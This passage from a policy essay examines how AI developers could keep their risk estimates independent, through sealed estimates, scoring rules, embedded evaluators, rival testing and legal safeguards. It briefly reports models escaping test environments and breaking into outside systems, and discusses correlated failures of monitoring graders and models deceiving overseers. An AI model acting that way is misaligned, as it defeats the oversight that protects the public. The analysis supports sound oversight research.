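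Amodei and Altman speak for their companies, so their warnings may state an agreed position rather than their own estimates. Cohen draws this distinction between what people accept and what they believe. Warnings about powerful AI can also impress investors and encourage rules that suit the company. People who lose something by speaking are more convincing. Jacob Coxon, a scientist who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they might not be able to control. Jon Benton, another employee who had recently left, said that AI companies were underinvesting in safety. Two departures don't establish what most researchers think, but they suggest that the leaders weren't inventing the worry, since some of their own staff shared it.

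Specific predictions are better still, because outsiders can check them later. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, without sufficient safeguards, an AI system might be able to lead swarms of agents in seizing much of the internet. By September 2027 it should be clearer whether he judged this well, though the result will be hard to interpret if safeguards improve before then.

So developers can speak candidly about danger without going along with what the group says. The other half of the proposal, in which the more optimistic developers hold back because the others are worried, hasn't happened so far. Under the September arrangement, the least worried company still has the most influence on the pace of the race.

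### How independent is the evidence?

Four leaders who formed their views separately could still all be wrong if they relied on the same kind of test. The published frameworks have much in common. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and of the twelve companies on its list, eleven cover chemical or biological weapons and at least ten cover cyberattacks. Only six explicitly include AI that automates AI research, and two include persuasion or manipulation. If the greatest danger turns out to be one that few companies look for, such as large-scale manipulation, their agreement that their models are acceptable will be weak evidence of safety.

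The thresholds are also similar. Anthropic asks whether a model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make such weapons, and OpenAI asks almost the same question about novices. The companies may agree because they consulted the same experts and reached a sensible conclusion. But if novices are not the main danger, several companies will be measuring the wrong thing for the same reason.

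AI developers also share some of the same outside evaluators. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and METR has also tested OpenAI's models. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from both companies. An experienced evaluator may find more than a company's own staff would, but if it overlooks a problem at one company, it will probably overlook the same problem at the others.

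A shared evaluator can make comparisons between two models more accurate, because any mistake it makes equally about both cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in two scores, the variance of the difference is half what it would be with independent errors, while the variance of their average is one and a half times as large. Shared tests are therefore better for judging which of two models is more dangerous than for judging whether either is safe. Competitor-relative clauses depend on such comparisons, so companies that rely on these clauses have a reason to adopt common tests, even though those tests make their estimates of absolute risk less independent.

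OpenAI has proposed industry-wide thresholds. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's own figures despite their commercial sensitivity. Those figures would help a rival judge how capable OpenAI's models are. However, a model could become much better at deceiving its overseers without a matching change in how well it predicts text, and companies that all tracked perplexity could all miss this. OpenAI also suggested using other evaluations and giving priority to whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

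The July failures at OpenAI and Anthropic would also be less independent as warnings to the industry if the same contractor had built the test environments at both companies, because a single mistake could have left a way out of each. Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, has worked on hacking tests for models from both developers, but that alone doesn't connect it to either company's incidents. Even with a shared fault, the incidents would provide some separate evidence, because the fault could explain how the models reached the internet but not why they then broke into other organizations' systems.

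Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing past evaluations. A developer that has reported none may have safer models or may not have checked, so a regulator comparing companies would need to know how thoroughly each had looked before treating a lack of reports as evidence of safety.

Developers increasingly rely on AI models to look for problems. Anthropic's plans include using AI to analyze logs of its own development work for signs of danger. Two companies that use different models as graders may still not get independent judgments, because the models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers.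 The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A developer that asks a rival's model for a second opinion may therefore get advice that is less independent than it seems, and a more favorable verdict if the two models are similar.

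The effect could be large even at moderate correlations. If two graders each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same action 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, this rises to 5.5%. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because neither study measured how often graders miss the kinds of danger that worry AI developers, and both used models that are now more than a year old. A developer could measure how often its own graders all miss the same action by planting known examples of dangerous behavior in its logs and counting how many every grader overlooks.

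## What would keep developers' risk estimates separate?

Developers' risk estimates may not be independent if one developer hears a rival's number before settling on its own, or if they all make the same mistake because they ran the same tests. Keeping estimates sealed until every developer has settled on one prevents copying, but only different tests or different testers can expose a shared mistake. Neither remedy will help if company lawyers tell staff not to write down a worrying number.

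### Sealed estimates

Suppose five developers agree to estimate the risk from the same kind of model every six months. They need a question precise enough to have an answer, such as how likely it is that publishing the weights of a model with certain abilities would contribute to more than 50 deaths within two years. Researchers at each developer write down their own answers before they meet. The developer then settles on an estimate and a plausible range, and sends them to a custodian with its reasons, including the tests it relied on. The custodian opens all five submissions at once on a fixed date. The developers read one another's reasons, argue about them and privately submit second estimates, while the originals stay on record.

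Developers that don't trust any custodian could each publish a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint of their document, and release the document once all five fingerprints were public. Any later change to the document would change its fingerprint. If the document contained only a number, the developer would have to add a long random string, or rivals could compute the fingerprint of every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. But a developer that disliked the other four numbers could still refuse to reveal its own, so a custodian is probably the better choice.

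The procedure is a variant of the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. In a study that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a given amount. They answered a series of questionnaires without meeting, and between rounds the researchers passed on considerations that other experts had raised. The first answers ran from 50 bombs to 5,000. By the end, the highest was about twice the lowest, but nobody ever found out whether the experts had converged on the right number.

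Later researchers tested Delphi on questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these studies in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999) and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Compared with groups that simply talked, Delphi groups were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. In *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991), however, Fred Woudenberg found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods. He thought that participants agreed mainly because they saw the group's average between rounds and felt pressure to move towards it. If he is right, the second round can cause the herding that the first prevents, which is a good reason to keep the first-round estimates.

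In a newer version, the IDEA protocol (for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), participants do not have to reach a consensus. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested it in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 outcomes on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Each person gave a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and a confidence level, then discussed the answers and answered again privately. The pooled answers were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and discussion made both more accurate.

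Discussion has done less to narrow disagreement about AI risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 people estimated the chances of various catastrophes, first alone and then in teams. After months of argument, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median among forecasters with excellent track records was 0.38%. The two groups had hardly moved towards each other. Developers who opened their sealed estimates should therefore expect to keep disagreeing.

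Sealing the estimates would prevent the distortion in the earlier three-developer example, where the first estimate made up two thirds of the average. It wouldn't help with errors from a common source. No leading developer appears to have announced such an exchange with its rivals.

### Publishing and combining the numbers

If the custodian publishes names with the estimates, outsiders can learn which developers judge well. But companies are then also tempted to defend their earlier figures, as members of Sweden's central bank seem to have done once the minutes named them. Leaving names out removes only some of that pressure, because with just five developers, readers will guess who gave an estimate far above the rest if one company has been warning loudly about the danger.

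Delaying the names might work better. The custodian could publish the numbers at once and add the names after a few years, or once the question has an answer. The custodian would have to hold back the reasons until then too, because a description of a company's tests would identify the company. Meanwhile, the custodian could report how many of the five relied on the same outside test, so that readers don't count that test as separate evidence for each estimate.

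Readers who want a single figure can take the mean or the median. The median is harder to move by exaggerating, but it can be less accurate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the median of five estimates is only about as accurate as the mean of three or four.

The custodian can publish all five estimates, so a single figure is needed only for a rule that automatically restricts a release. The median is probably the safer choice for such a rule, because developers will have a strong motive to manipulate the result. The rule could also require a closer look whenever any estimate is, say, at least five times the median, in case one developer has found a real danger that the others missed.

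### Can a scoring rule reward honesty?

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example in 1950. The forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance that outsiders will break its model's safeguards within a month. The table shows its penalty for three possible reports.

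| Reported chance | Penalty if the safeguards break | Penalty if they hold | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A developer that believes the probability is p but reports q adds (q − p)² to its expected penalty, so its expected penalty is lowest when it honestly reports p.

For rare events this extra penalty is tiny. A developer that believes the chance of a catastrophe is 1% but reports 0.1% adds only 0.000081 to its expected penalty. Even if the largest possible penalty were $100 million, understating the risk tenfold would cost the developer $8,100 on average, far less than it would gain by releasing a major model a week earlier. Outsiders would also struggle to detect the understatement. If the true risk is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance of a decade without a catastrophe, after which a developer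 that reported 0.1% every year will have a better score than an honest one.

Some rules punish a confident mistake much more heavily, but a bankrupt company cannot pay a heavy penalty. If the catastrophe would leave nobody to collect, the developer only cares about the penalty it would owe if nothing happens. It minimizes that penalty by reporting zero risk, whatever it believes.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting other groups' answers, to avoid waiting for the outcome. Among AI developers, this could reward herding. If four developers share a blind spot, the fifth would score best by predicting their mistake. Scoring rules are better suited to questions that have an answer within months, such as whether safeguards will break or how often a monitoring system will miss planted examples. A developer's record on those questions is some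 evidence of its judgment, though skill at predicting ordinary failures may not carry over to unprecedented ones.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator with its own methods might find a danger that scoring misses because nobody tested for it. The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 could also see a company's unpublished tests and talk to staff who disagree with its official view.

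Anthropic was the first developer to give an outside evaluator access similar to an employee's. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started working with this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company can remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data. METR may publicly describe the kind of material removed and dispute the reasons, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is the only evaluator with this level of access so far. SecureBio, a nonprofit that conducts narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

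OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organizations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how they divide the work. Apollo Research asks whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR assesses alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, while Goodfire analyzes models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Four different methods should uncover more blind spots than one, but the evaluators are mostly answering different questions, so their reports don't amount to four opinions on whether a model is safe.

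The access is also narrower than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but thought the program fell short of the pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI with limited access. The team may publicly explain what limited its work, a right it considers essential. Without that explanation, a reader cannot tell whether an evaluator found nothing or was unable to look.

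An evaluator embedded at a company can also adopt the company's view. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew on evidence that included a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. An evaluator should use such material, but if it reads the company's conclusion first, it is like the second developer in a cascade. It could avoid this by examining the raw evidence and recording its own estimate before reading the company's review.

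Developers can undo the benefit themselves by deferring to the evaluator. Suppose five developers and one evaluator each make an independent, equally accurate estimate. If all six report their own estimates, the average is as accurate as one of six independent estimates. If each developer instead moves halfway to the evaluator's figure before reporting, the average of the five developers' reports is only as accurate as one of 3.3 independent estimates. Including the evaluator's figure as a sixth report lowers this to 2.7, because it adds weight to the estimate that already has the most. This is a realistic concern because METR now works inside two of the leading developers.

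More companies will soon have outside assessors. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported in early December that the six signatories of the White House accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The audits would add more information if each company hired a different auditor with its own methods than if all six hired the same one.

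The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted with colleagues, would make some outside review compulsory. The largest developers would have to retain organizations licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X. Congress's auditors would check every year whether there were enough licensed organizations and whether they were independent. The annual check is a good idea, because if only two or three organizations qualify, the same few people will judge every company. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

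### Tests by rivals

Rivals already have the skills and equipment to test one another's models. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its in-house tests on the other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported for Anthropic, in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. They found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than they had expected to help simulated users with harmful requests, including planning attacks. OpenAI (2025) published its results on Anthropic's models the same day.

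This exercise added separate judgments because each company used tests the other had not designed. Bowman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's results helped them learn about limitations in their own models. They also published findings that favored a competitor, which is mild evidence that they reported honestly.

However, the companies tested only models that were already public. Anthropic's researchers could not use tests that required access to the models' private reasoning, and they warned against precise comparisons. The companies also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which gave each a chance to soften its criticism after seeing how the other had treated it. They could have kept this exchange but deposited their original findings with a custodian beforehand.

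Musk's proposal would move such tests ahead of release, when the results could still affect the decision. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Musk named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies. With Musk's SpaceXAI, there would be eight or nine developers, and if each reviewed one new model from every other, they would need 56 or 72 reviews. They could instead draw two reviewers by lot for each model, which would require fewer reviews and make it harder for two companies to trade favorable ones.

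A reviewer that competes with the developer may exaggerate dangers to delay a release. The group can tolerate some exaggeration if reviewers must show their evidence, because another company can repeat a test that supposedly broke a safeguard. A lenient review is harder to catch, because a reviewer who skips a test leaves no result to check. Reviewers would also learn about unreleased products, so companies would probably want them to work on the developer's premises. None of the companies appears to have started pre-release reviews of this kind.

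### A common standards body

Hassabis's proposed standards body would test frontier models before release (Business Standard). He based it on FINRA, the private American body that oversees securities brokers. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

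The companies hoped to launch the group without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It doesn't appear to have opened by early December. The lack of government oversight is an important difference from FINRA, which needs approval from a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, for most of its rule changes.

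A standards body could keep companies from lowering their protections to match a careless rival, but it could also make their risk estimates much less independent. If five developers accept the body's estimate without making their own, there will be one estimate instead of five. To be as accurate as the average of five independent estimates, the body's estimate would need a typical error less than half that of a single developer's. With good staff and access to every company's models, the body might achieve that, but its remaining mistakes would affect all the companies at once, as happened when foreign regulators relied on the American certification of the 737 MAX.

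The body could avoid much of this by requiring each developer to run a minimum set of tests and add some of its own. It could also hold developers' sealed estimates and open them before announcing its own findings. A developer whose estimate was well above the body's would then already be on record. Whether companies would give the body honest estimates depends partly on how the law would let others use them.

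### Could an honest estimate be used against its author?

In an American lawsuit over harm from an AI model, the injured person's lawyers could probably show the jury the developer's own risk estimate. Under Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent offers it as evidence. Rule 407 stops plaintiffs from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, but it does not exclude a warning written beforehand.

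A high estimate could also increase the damages. Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows punitive damages against a defendant who showed "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. The evidence showed that Ford had learned of the danger from crash tests and knew how cheaply it could reduce that danger. If a developer recorded a 20% chance of serious harm, released the model anyway and then caused that harm, a plaintiff would have similar evidence.

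A developer that records a 20% estimate and withholds the model faces much less legal risk, because there is no release to sue over. A high estimate is therefore legally safer to record if the developer then defers to a cautious group, and more dangerous if it defers to a group that favors release, because it will have acted against its own written warning.

Publishing a falsely low estimate carries legal risks too. California's Senate Bill 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 also forbids listed companies such as Alphabet, which owns Google, from misleading investors about important facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share offerings,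 the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that publishes an honest estimate with the evidence behind it therefore faces less legal risk than one whose public assurances contradict its internal estimates. A cautious lawyer may still think it safest to have no estimate at all.

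Congress addressed a similar problem for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can send their analyses of medical errors to patient safety organizations, and plaintiffs generally cannot use those analyses in court, though they can still use the original medical records. American law has no comparable privilege for AI risk estimates. Such a privilege would encourage candor, but it would also deprive people injured by a reckless developer of useful evidence. They would lose less evidence if the privilege covered only the estimate itself and they could still use test results.

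### What the law already requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, and to describe how much outside evaluators were involved. For models used only inside the company, developers send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't have to release them under public records law. Developers don't have to state a probability, so a company can comply without producing a figure comparable with a rival's.

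European rules come closer. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Under the accompanying *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm and report to the European Commission's AI Office. Meta declined to sign, and signatories may give their estimates in words instead of numbers. Still, the AI Office receives reports from several rivals that cannot see one another's full submissions. If it asked them all to answer the same numerical question by the same date, it would have sealed estimates without creating a new institution.

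### Employees who disagree

A company's single risk estimate can hide disagreement among its staff, so legal protection for employees who disagree also affects how much outsiders learn. Senate Bill 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If such an employee reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, the developer may not retaliate against them for reporting it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

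These protections may not cover an engineer who notices a danger outside their own job. They also may not cover a researcher who thinks the risk is 8% when the company's figure is 2%, because the law was written for people who report a danger rather than a different probability. Embedded evaluators give staff another way to share their disagreement, since Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues. A company that wanted to check its own estimate could go further and send the custodian every researcher's sealed estimate, without names, along with its official one.

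### Can rivals discuss risk without breaking antitrust law?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of cooperation between competitors against the harm to competition, but they condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without doing so. In December 2024 the federal government withdrew its general guidelines from 2000 on when competitors may work together. It had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows its contributors still debating in November whether companies needed clearer guidance.

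Officials have sounded relaxed about AI companies cooperating on safety but hostile to a special antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for one, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited the companies to bring him their concerns. He also pointed to a 2014 federal policy statement that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control and about cyber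 and biological threats.

Sealed estimates fit the existing rules fairly well. The lawyers quoted by Mondaq advise companies to define any cooperation narrowly, limit sensitive exchanges and keep making their own decisions. A developer that reports to a custodian can do all of this. However, an estimate for an unreleased model also reveals that the model exists and may be nearly ready. Estimates about a general kind of model would reveal less.

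The other half of the proposal carries more legal risk. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint research and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount, but it doesn't legalize agreements to delay a product.

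Developers therefore take less legal risk by sharing their estimates than by promising to act on them together. Each could still read the published estimates and decide alone to hold its model back, since the Sherman Act's ban applies only to agreements. But a court might infer a secret agreement if several companies held back at once after private meetings. It would be harder to tell whether they had agreed if each company separately adopted a public rule, such as withholding any model whose median risk estimate exceeds 6%. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.
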